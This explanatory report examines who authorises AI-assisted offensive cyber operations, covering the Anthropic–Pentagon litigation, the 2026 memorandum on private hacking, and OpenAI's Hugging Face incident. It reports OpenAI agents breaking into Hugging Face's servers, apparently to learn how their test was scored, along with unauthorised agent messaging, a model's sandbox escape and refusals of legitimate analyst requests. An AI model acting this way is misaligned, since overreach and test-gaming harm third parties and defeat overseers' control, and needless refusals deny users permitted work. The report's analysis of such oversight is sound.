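British ministers authorise operations under several laws. Some hacking warrants also need a judge's approval, a step the American military process lacks. An independent commissioner reviews the use of these powers, and a parliamentary committee that meets mostly in secret oversees the intelligence side. Britain's published principles are easier for the public to understand than a classified memorandum, but they are too general to determine who may approve a particular operation, and they do not address how an agent that chooses its own route can be precise. Britain has no public equivalent of the American duty to notify legislators within 48 hours.

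Much less is reliably known about China. In April 2024 President Xi Jinping dissolved the branch of the armed forces that had handled cyber, space and information operations, and created a separate Cyberspace Force. It answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency, carries out much of the country's foreign espionage and often relies on private contractors. Rudd describes a substantial military cyber force supported by China's defence, security and technology companies.

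American officials accuse China of gaining access to power, transport and other critical systems so that it could disrupt them in a war. Sutton names two groups, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. The public evidence of preparation for sabotage is stronger for Volt Typhoon, since Salt Typhoon is best known for spying on telephone companies. China denies responsibility for both.

China has published no law comparable to sections 394 and 395, so outsiders cannot tell which operations need Xi's approval or what rules apply to agents. Central control over the armed forces does not guarantee close control over contractors who choose many of their own targets. Even if GTG-1002 was a Chinese state operation, Anthropic's account does not identify who, if anyone, had to approve its human operators' decisions.

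## Anthropic, the Pentagon and the NSA

Commanders, military lawyers and congressional committees oversee American cyber operations from within the government. In early 2026 Anthropic tried to impose two limits from outside, as a condition of supplying its models to the Pentagon. Neither limit covered offensive cyber operations, because Anthropic had already agreed to let the military use its models for them. The Pentagon blacklisted the company, and two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon could do so.

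### The contract and the two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin in August, sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, then signed a two-year agreement with the company in July 2025 worth up to $200 million.

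That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks its targets without human involvement.

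Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law does not address some of the things AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who should decide how Claude could be used.

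At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to the military, designating it a supply-chain risk and stopping it from working with the Pentagon or its affiliates. Alternatively, he might treat it as indispensable to the military and use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

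On 26 February, Amodei publicly wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted, though he accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations and written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

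### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The second law defines a supply-chain risk more broadly than the first, as PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) points out.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
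| Typical case | A supplier with ties to a foreign intelligence service hides malicious code in a military radio | The same, but possibly also a supplier that openly restricts what its product will do |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the appeals court's majority |
| Ruling | Judge Lin in California, 27 August: designation unlawful | D.C. Circuit court of appeals, 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

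Judge Lin suspended the government's measures in March. In August she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. According to her order, Michael wrote the four-page risk assessment one working day after Hegseth had announced its conclusion, although the Pentagon's rules assign such assessments to its intelligence chief. Hegseth also did not give Congress the required explanation of why no milder measure would do.

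The main concern in the assessment was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. After the company showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, government lawyers stopped pursuing that argument and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. They also conceded that no law let Hegseth ban contractors from all business with the company.

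The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the second law. According to MeriTalk, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. In September the majority upheld the designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

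The majority relied on two main pieces of evidence, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would violate its terms. Judge Lin's account of what appear to be the same events is much milder. In the first case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the refusals when it learned of them. In the second, an unnamed executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to a Pentagon software supplier. The executive apparently did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. On either account, Anthropic is not known to have blocked an operation,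 but the majority needed only a reasonable fear that it might.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic had put its limits in the contract, unlike a saboteur, who hides what the product will do.

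Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their Pentagon work, but the appeals court's decision does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged them to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction, since courts of appeals rehear very few cases this way.

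### The reported work inside the NSA

In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to adapt Mythos and help the agency use it for offensive operations. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Two of them said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It is unknown whether the engineers take part in live operations. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not answer TechCrunch's request for comment. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and an exemption from the Pentagon's ban reportedly made the arrangement possible.

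There is better evidence that the NSA has Mythos than there is about how the agency uses it. Axios had reported in April, also from unnamed sources, that the NSA was using the model, and Anthropic told the California court that it had given government partners access. The NSA may have begun by searching its own systems and widely used Microsoft products for flaws, according to CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA*. The magazine also quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying that contractors' staff with security clearances have always worked beside the operators of such programmes. Krell's comment makes the Financial Times account plausible but does not confirm it.

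If the account is right, it weakens the Pentagon's case for a general ban. Officials can reasonably accept a risk for a few valuable uses that they would not accept across the whole military. But by exempting one of its most sensitive agencies, the Pentagon would have shown that it could manage the risk case by case. Hegseth never explained why he rejected milder measures of this kind.

### Whether the two limits cover offensive cyber work

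Anthropic's public usage policy forbids ordinary customers from breaking into computer systems without permission. In June 2024 the company announced exceptions for selected government agencies, mainly so that they could analyse foreign intelligence, but said its restriction on "malicious cyber operations" would remain. By January 2026, according to Judge Lin's order, its separate policy for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection.

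Under that policy, neither limit would stop the NSA from using Claude to break into a Chinese ministry. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* suggests that Anthropic sees no conflict with its values because its demands were about protecting Americans. This explains the surveillance limit, but the weapons limit is not restricted to Americans.

The limits could still matter in unusual cases. Suppose the NSA uses a model to enter a foreign telephone company's network and copy millions of calls, some of them made by Americans. Whether this is mass surveillance of Americans depends on whether the term covers calls collected incidentally. Or suppose an AI agent chooses a power station as a target by itself and shuts it down, and hospital patients die as a result. Anthropic could call this lethal autonomous warfare, while the Pentagon could reply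 that the agent only attacked a machine.

An agent that only wipes a foreign server falls outside both limits, however little human supervision it has. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover it either. Amodei's argument about reliability still applies to such an agent, because its mistakes inside a foreign network could do serious harm. Anthropic can reasonably treat killing as a special case because it can't be undone, but the limits then leave most of the risk of offensive cyber operations to the military's own approval process.

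### What a supplier can enforce

On a classified network, where the customer runs the model, each of a developer's usual tools becomes weaker:

| Tool | On the developer's own service | On a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy and contract | The developer can compare what users do with what they agreed to | The developer can object to a breach only if it hears of one |
| Monitoring | Classifiers flag requests and can block them | Claude Gov, the version for national security users, records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see them and the system cannot block anything |
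| Model refusals | The developer can adjust them as problems appear | They keep working, but the developer can change them only by supplying a new model |
| Staff on site | Rarely needed | They may see misuse, but secrecy rules can prevent them from telling their managers |
| Withdrawal | Access ends within hours | The installed copy keeps running, and the developer can only refuse to supply the next one |

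Anthropic's two limits were purely contractual. If an agency had broken them in secret, the company would probably never have known.

Refusals are the only tool in the table that works without the developer seeing anything, but they are imprecise. According to PJ Media, Claude refused some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. A model trained to avoid violent material may refuse to summarize a terrorist's messages about a bomb, even when an analyst has a legitimate reason to ask. The same model could help with forbidden surveillance if an operator divided the work into harmless-looking pieces. The model also can't tell from a list of telephone numbers whether a court has approved the search.

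Engineers inside an agency can do more, such as declining to build a particular adaptation or warning the people they work with that the model handles a task badly. But their job is to make the model useful to the agency, and they may have little freedom to discuss their concerns with anyone outside it.

A supplier's most effective threat may be to withhold its next model, since an installed copy does not change. If abilities keep growing as fast as AISI's estimates suggest, a year-old model would be far behind, and an agency would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with its supplier. The supplier loses that leverage if a rival sells an equally good model, and GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within about a month.

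### What the state can do to a supplier

The government can buy from another supplier. Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to do so, and in May it reached agreements with eight companies on terms that permit lawful use. Under such terms, a supplier cannot veto a use that the law allows. The permitted uses can also change when Congress amends the law or government lawyers reinterpret it. Because those lawyers' opinions on particular cyber operations are generally secret, a company may be unable to find out what it has agreed to.

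After public criticism, OpenAI added safety clauses to its own Pentagon deal, and the Pentagon accepted them. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* takes this as a sign that the quarrel with Anthropic may have been political. That inference depends on the clauses' wording, because a clause that only restates existing law puts no new limits on the Pentagon. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the protections in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", but OpenAI had just won the work Anthropic lost, which may have influenced his view.

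Designating a company is more severe than taking business elsewhere because it also affects what contractors can use. Anthropic estimated that all the measures together, including Hegseth's ban on all dealings with it, would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. The designation under the first law was narrower than Hegseth's announcement suggested. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* lists the government's assurances to the California court, including that contractors could still use Claude for other customers.

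Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Using it to override the two limits would have been fairly simple in practice, since they were only contract terms. But if the Pentagon had wanted a Claude that never refused, it would have had to make Anthropic train a different model, and a law about directing production probably does not reach that far.

### Who should decide

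The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* describes the America First Policy Institute's submission to the D.C. Circuit, in which the institute argued that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. On this view, a supplier that can withhold or restrict an essential technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

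Michael told the court, for example, that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, even a well-meant offer of exceptions would have given the company a say in emergencies such as a missile attack, when a commander cannot wait for an executive to answer the phone.

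Anthropic's best argument is that a lawful use can still be unsafe. A company that knows its helicopter's rotor fails in icing conditions should be able to refuse to sell it for Arctic rescue, even if that use is legal. In an email of 15 January, Amodei based the proposed limits on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and where they fail. He denied second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running its operations. Some people with long experience of government support the company. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who urged the full court to rehear the case.

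This argument supports the limit on weapons better than the limit on surveillance. The developer has test results that bear directly on whether a model can tell a soldier from a farmer, and it can lift the limit when the results improve. The surveillance limit depends mainly on a judgement that the law has failed to keep up with technology. Anthropic's engineers have no special authority on that question, and Congress is the right body to settle it. But the company, like a law firm, does not need special authority to turn down work.

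A reasonable rule would let a supplier refuse a use openly and in advance, let the state then buy elsewhere, and bar the supplier from interfering once an operation has begun. Anthropic's position was close to this. It stated its limits in the contract, offered to help with the move to another supplier, and could not switch off an installed model. The government had good reason to stop relying on Claude for work that Anthropic's restrictions might disrupt, including work done by contractors, but no comparable reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude in its civilian business.

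The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes open refusal riskier for other companies. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so if motive is irrelevant, the Pentagon could designate almost any of them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making the ruling sound sweeping, and the majority did require a reasonable basis for each designation. Even so, suppliers that have seen how Anthropic was treated have a reason to say less about their models' faults, which commanders need to know about before they use the models.

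Even if Anthropic wins, its limits will apply only to its own models. If Anthropic refuses work, the Pentagon can give it to a company that accepts any lawful use, or use an open-weight model with no supplier to object. Only Congress could set a limit that applies to every model the military uses.

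## The August 2026 memorandum on private companies

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, orders a programme in which vetted American companies, under federal control, spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. It lets companies do the hacking themselves, whereas Anthropic supplied the government with a tool and tried to limit its use. Contractors have long supplied equipment to the people who run such operations. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, called the instruction to "do the operations yourself" the real departure, according to IST's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026).

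The administration had earlier denied wanting companies to join an offensive campaign. CyberScoop reported that Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said he was talking only about companies telling the government what threats they faced. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* justifies the programme by citing the more than $20.8 billion that American consumers reported losing to cyber-enabled crime in 2025.

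The memorandum requires companies to get the government's approval for each operation. It does not permit "hack back", in which a victim breaks into its attacker's computers on its own authority. The National Coordination Center in Virginia, where federal agencies work together against organised crime, is to run the programme under two directors, one chosen by the attorney general and one by the secretary of homeland security.

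### Surveillance, effects and Critical Outcomes

A Cyber Surveillance Operation means entering a computer system without its owner's permission, mainly to collect information, while trying to stay undetected. An example is copying a gang's list of victims. The operation can include some manipulation or brief disruption if the spying requires it, as long as the operators do not intend to cause physical effects or make the system less usable. A Cyber Effects Operation manipulates, disrupts or destroys a system, the information on it or the infrastructure it controls, for example by wiping the gang's server.

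The directors may not approve an operation that would result in a "Critical Outcome". An action counts as one if it is likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Because of the word "likely", the ban might not cover an operation with a one-in-ten chance of killing a hospital patient. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) also points out that the memorandum does not settle whether someone more senior could approve such an operation.

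### An operation from tip to report

Trump left the detailed procedures to the directors but specified much of what the procedures must contain. Suppose a criminal ring abroad uses fake investment websites to empty the accounts of members of an Ohio credit union. The credit union traces the websites to a server in the Netherlands and gives the server's address to a participating company with which it has a commercial agreement. The company must disclose that agreement to the coordination centre.

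The company uses the government's standard templates to propose entering the server, copying the list of victims and then deleting the ring's software. Other agencies, including the State Department and the intelligence services, check the proposal for conflicts with their own work. The FBI, for example, may be about to charge the ring's leader. Leiserson doubts that the programme can be both fast and well coordinated, because these checks use up the time that hiring companies was supposed to save.

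If the operation is directed at an American or raises other constitutional or legal problems, the Justice Department reviews it, and approval must wait for any necessary court order. The two directors then review the whole package, and the company may enter the server only after they give it written approval and directions. The company acts on the government's behalf and under its supervision, and reports what it did and what it learned about the ring.

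If the company's staff discover that they have followed the ring's data onto a machine in Texas, they must stop, limit what they keep and share about Americans, and immediately notify the centre, which tells the Justice Department. If they instead come to believe that an approved operation may cause a Critical Outcome, the memorandum requires immediate notice but does not expressly require them to stop. The procedures should add a duty to stop, because the harm could occur while the company waits for an answer.

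The directors must report on the programme to the president's homeland security adviser and the national cyber director by 8 February 2027 and every year after that. The published text does not require any reports to Congress. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, is succeeding Cairncross as national cyber director, so he will not be in that post to receive the first report.

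### Vetting, bonds and paying clients

To join, a company must meet standards for technical skill, experience of cyber operations, secure premises and staff vetting. The government must review each company's participation at least once a year. The Justice and Homeland Security departments may also require a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaches its contract. Losing $1 million would have little effect on a large defence contractor but could ruin one of the small specialist firms that the programme is also meant to attract.

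The law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) advises companies to consider what would happen if they declined to carry out an approved operation, and notes that the memorandum does not define non-compliance. Companies have good reason to consider this, given how the Pentagon treated Anthropic when the company refused certain work.

The memorandum also does not settle who pays the participating companies. Federal law generally stops agencies from accepting free services, so Cooper and Chertoff expect the government to address payment when it invites companies to apply. Leiserson had seen no budget for it by late August. Participating companies may make commercial agreements with the businesses and public agencies that supply threat information, and the published text does not prevent those businesses and agencies from paying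 them.

Such payments could distort the choice of targets. If a bank pays a company millions of dollars a year and a rural hospital pays nothing, the company has a reason to propose operations against the bank's attackers first and to exaggerate the threat those attackers pose. The directors would know about the contract, but much of their evidence would come from the company that benefits from it. They could reduce this problem by having government analysts check the evidence independently and by banning fees that depend on an operation's approval or success.

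Jason Kikta, another member of IST's panel, called it "farcical" to think that private companies could identify attackers better than the NSA. He may underrate what companies learn from their clients' networks, which the NSA may never see because it spies abroad. That knowledge is a good reason to ask companies for information, but a weaker one to let them propose the targets.

### Gangs with ties to a state

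The programme may target any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against the US government, Americans or American interests, unless the group is an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction. Officials must assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* concludes that this definition can include gangs that receive state support.

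Russia is a particularly difficult case, as Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* (2026) suggests. In 2024 British police said that Evil Corp, a Russian gang that had stolen large sums from banks, had also carried out attacks and espionage for Russian intelligence. Such a gang works partly for itself, so it could be a target even if everyone knew about its government work.

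The presumption is sensible because states use criminals partly to make their own involvement hard to prove, and a rule that required proof of independence would protect every gang whose connections were unclear. Cooper and Chertoff think the administration may have written the presumption with these state proxies in mind. But a lack of clear intelligence is poor evidence that a group is independent, especially if its sponsor is good at hiding its involvement. A company could disable a server it believed belonged to a fraud ring when it was actually attacking a foreign intelligence service during a diplomatic crisis.

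Agencies are meant to coordinate to catch such mistakes, but a classified annex governs both the workflow and the framework for deciding whether a group is a valid target. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a State Department objection stops an operation or only delays it. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a gang that knew the criteria could try to look state-run. The government could still publish which agencies have a veto and who settles disagreements.

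Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told the IST panel that the memorandum also sets no clear limits on the kinds of crime it covers. When someone asked whether the programme could be used to spy on foreign groups trying to influence American politics, he could not rule it out, though he hoped existing law would forbid it.

### What a contractor risks

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would make these operations crimes if section 1030(f) did not exempt lawfully authorised government work. The memorandum relies on that exemption by making each company's work part of a federal agency's activity. According to Cooper and Chertoff, no court has directly decided whether the exemption protects a private company working for the government.

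The exemption also requires lawful authority but does not supply it. Bailey stressed that a president cannot override the hacking and surveillance statutes by memorandum. If an FBI agent would need a court order to search a computer, hiring a company to do it should not remove the requirement. When the FBI has disrupted networks of hijacked computers, it has usually had a court's permission, cooperated with foreign police, or both.

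Companies may lose some legal powers by joining. Communications providers can take some steps to protect their own networks that they cannot take as agents of the government, because the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches apply to government agents.

Approval protects a company only while it follows its instructions. Cooper and Chertoff read a recent Supreme Court decision involving the military contractor Fluor as denying contractors immunity from civil suits over conduct that the government did not specifically order or authorise. It is unclear whether the immunity that protects federal officers from state prosecution extends to private companies, and no equivalent doctrine protects companies from federal prosecution. Weinstein, Podair and Saini give a similar warning in the title of their October 2026 paper, *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators*.

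The government could promise to cover a company's losses, but it generally cannot make an open-ended commitment to spend money that Congress has not approved. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) describes an exception for "unusually hazardous" risks. Agencies commonly use the exception for nuclear work, advanced aerospace and weapons. The law firm wants clearer guidance on whether it covers hazardous cyber work.

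American approval offers even less protection abroad. If the operation against the fraud ring also wiped a Dutch shop's orders, the shop could sue and Dutch prosecutors could charge the people responsible. Government hackers can often avoid arrest by staying in their own country, but a multinational company may have offices, bank accounts and staff in the Netherlands. The Dutch government could also hold the United States responsible, because international law generally attributes to a state what a company does on its instructions. Bailey told the panel that companies are "buying a lot of risk without much protection". Jen Ellis, another panellist, expected cautious large companies to subcontract the work to firms without foreign operations, if the programme allows it.

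The law of armed conflict would seldom apply, since acting against a fraud ring is ordinarily law enforcement. It could apply if the United States were at war and the supposed gang was helping the enemy's army. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* warns that adversaries may regard participating companies as combatants. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, but they do not gain a soldier's immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war. An enemy that captured contractors could therefore try them for hacking that a soldier could have done lawfully.

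Other governments have concentrated on the market for hacking tools and services. Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to reduce the spread and irresponsible use of commercial spyware, exploits and hacking for hire. A voluntary code of practice for states followed in 2025, organised around accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. It asks governments to regulate companies that sell these capabilities and to control their own use of them. The American programme would do fairly well on precision and internal oversight if the directors really examine every package. It would do worse on transparency, because its annex is secret and its reports stay inside the White House. The code could not force any change, since it has no means of enforcement.

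### Written approval and AI agents

The memorandum does not mention AI agents, although it directs the coordination centre to use automation where appropriate. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, written in August by a member of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that the text does not exclude them. According to the essay, the administration is probably open to using AI agents, since adversaries already use them and AI companies are working more closely with the Pentagon.

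Written approval of each operation suits an AI agent poorly, as does a military commander's approval of a plan, because the agent decides many of its steps during the operation. If the directors approved only a goal, such as disabling the fraud ring's websites, the agent would make many of the decisions that the memorandum reserves for officials. If it reached the websites by breaking into the Dutch hosting company's control system, it would be unclear whether anyone had approved that intrusion.

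The directors could reduce this problem if each approval set the kind of technical limits that could confine the Army's agents and required the agent to ask before exceeding them. Such limits would also help the company. If immunity covers only conduct that the government specifically authorised, a vague approval gives the agent more freedom but leaves the company exposed to lawsuits. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent that bypasses its limits would, by definition, be acting outside government supervision.

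Agents also weaken the duty to stop, which begins when the company discovers that an operation has gone too far. If an agent connected to the machine in Texas just after its supervisor went home, the company might not discover the mistake until morning. An agent issuing one command every five seconds would issue 5,760 in eight hours. Software that checks a machine's location before the agent connects would help, though criminals often disguise where their servers are.

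The Just Security essay proposes eight safeguards for any use of AI in the programme. Several go well beyond the memorandum's general requirements:

| Proposed safeguard | Closest requirement in the memorandum |
|---|---|
| Test each AI system on realistic, secure cyber ranges before use | Companies must show technical skill and proven performance |
| Have senior officials certify that the system is fit and political leaders certify that its use is appropriate, and send Congress every decision with reasons | Directors approve each operation, with no required notice to Congress |
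| Monitor the system in real time during testing and use | Companies must keep the centre fully informed |
| Build in ways to intervene, constrain the system or shut it down, and train operators to use them | Companies must stop when they discover that they have exceeded their limits |
| Keep detailed, timely and tamper-proof logs | Companies must report on their activities |
| Allow AI operations only against targets where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk | Any group that meets the general definition may be a target |
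| Set stronger penalties for breach of contract, negligence or recklessness | The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million |
| Report operations that exceed their limits more strictly, including to Congress and, as far as possible, the public | Companies notify the centre, which notifies the Justice Department |

Shutdown controls and reliable logs are the most urgent of these, because without them a company could not stop a runaway agent or find out afterwards what it had done. Narrowing the targets matters too, since even a well-tested agent will sometimes make mistakes, and mistakes are riskier when the target is a gang with state connections. The list does not fully answer the question about written approval, because certifying an agent for general use does not settle which steps it may take on a particular server.

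According to the essay, officials could relax the safeguards as methods of controlling AI improve. Its recommendations are compatible with the FBI's strategy of 9 September, which, Mondaq's *Declassified* reports, provides for AI agents under human review and legal controls. The strategy sets no rules for companies in the new programme, but the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, could write the same condition into their contracts.

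### Whether the programme has begun

The directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to establish the procedures, and no operation may go ahead until the procedures are in place. The government seems not to have published them or named any company it has accepted. It may have finished them in secret, since the memorandum does not require publication. But *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that the government was still moving to appoint the programme's leaders on 15 October, so it is doubtful that the procedures were ready on time.

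The same coordination centre has also started a less aggressive partnership with companies. Help Net Security's *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims' cash* (2026) describes the centre's new Threat Disruption Center, which passes intelligence quickly between investigators and private firms. The firms can pause victims' payments, take down malicious websites and ban scammers' social media accounts under their own terms of service. The government handles prosecutions and court-authorised seizures.

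In the Ohio case, this partnership could have stopped members' money from reaching the ring without anyone breaking into the Dutch server. It would probably not have recovered the list of victims or destroyed the ring's software, and it works only if the companies that the criminals use agree to help. But a bank that pauses an innocent customer's payment can release it the next day.

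## OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face and authority inside a company

Under the August memorandum, two officials must approve each operation in writing before a company breaks into anyone's computers. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the website where developers share models and data, without anyone's approval. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, and they seem to have attacked mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

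### Who noticed and who decided

The test itself was routine, and OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) does not name the person who approved the test or describe a separate decision about the risk to outsiders. Together with the technical report that OpenAI published on the same day, 26 August, it does show what staff knew at each stage:

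| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent passing messages without permission, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the cyber test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5–7 July | An outage revealed that agents had taken control of an internal service | Responders closed the routes they knew about and told the supplier, and the tests restarted on 7 July |
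| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before, without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led to the agents and, a day later, to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the test, told Hugging Face and then told the public |
| 23–29 July | The investigation identified the models involved | OpenAI shut them down and locked away their weights |

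The attack on Hugging Face's servers began on 11 July, two weeks after the on-call staff let the test continue. By then OpenAI had enough evidence to stop the test, but it was spread across teams. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand that agents had been communicating with each other, although a different team had seen this in May. They treated the problem as a set of software flaws, fixed those flaws and restarted the test with the same model, which found new flaws.

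In the technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its shorter account says that they "should have".

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made a harsher charge, writing to the company that it "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and continued anyway. The published record supports a narrower charge, that some employees knew of the behaviour and that people with more authority either did not hear of it or did not see what it meant. It is hard to establish more because the only detailed account of who knew what comes from OpenAI. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company without payment. They studied what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but MeriTalk notes that they did not determine when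 OpenAI became aware of the behaviour.

### The pauses and the new rules

OpenAI's first large pause in training came in August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the newest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

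In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. According to press reports, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

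These decisions cost OpenAI money and delayed its work, which is some evidence that it took the danger seriously. But the company decided when to pause, what had to change and when the change was sufficient, and no outsider had to agree before training resumed. The September escape happened after the August repairs, so OpenAI was too optimistic at least once about whether its changes were sufficient.

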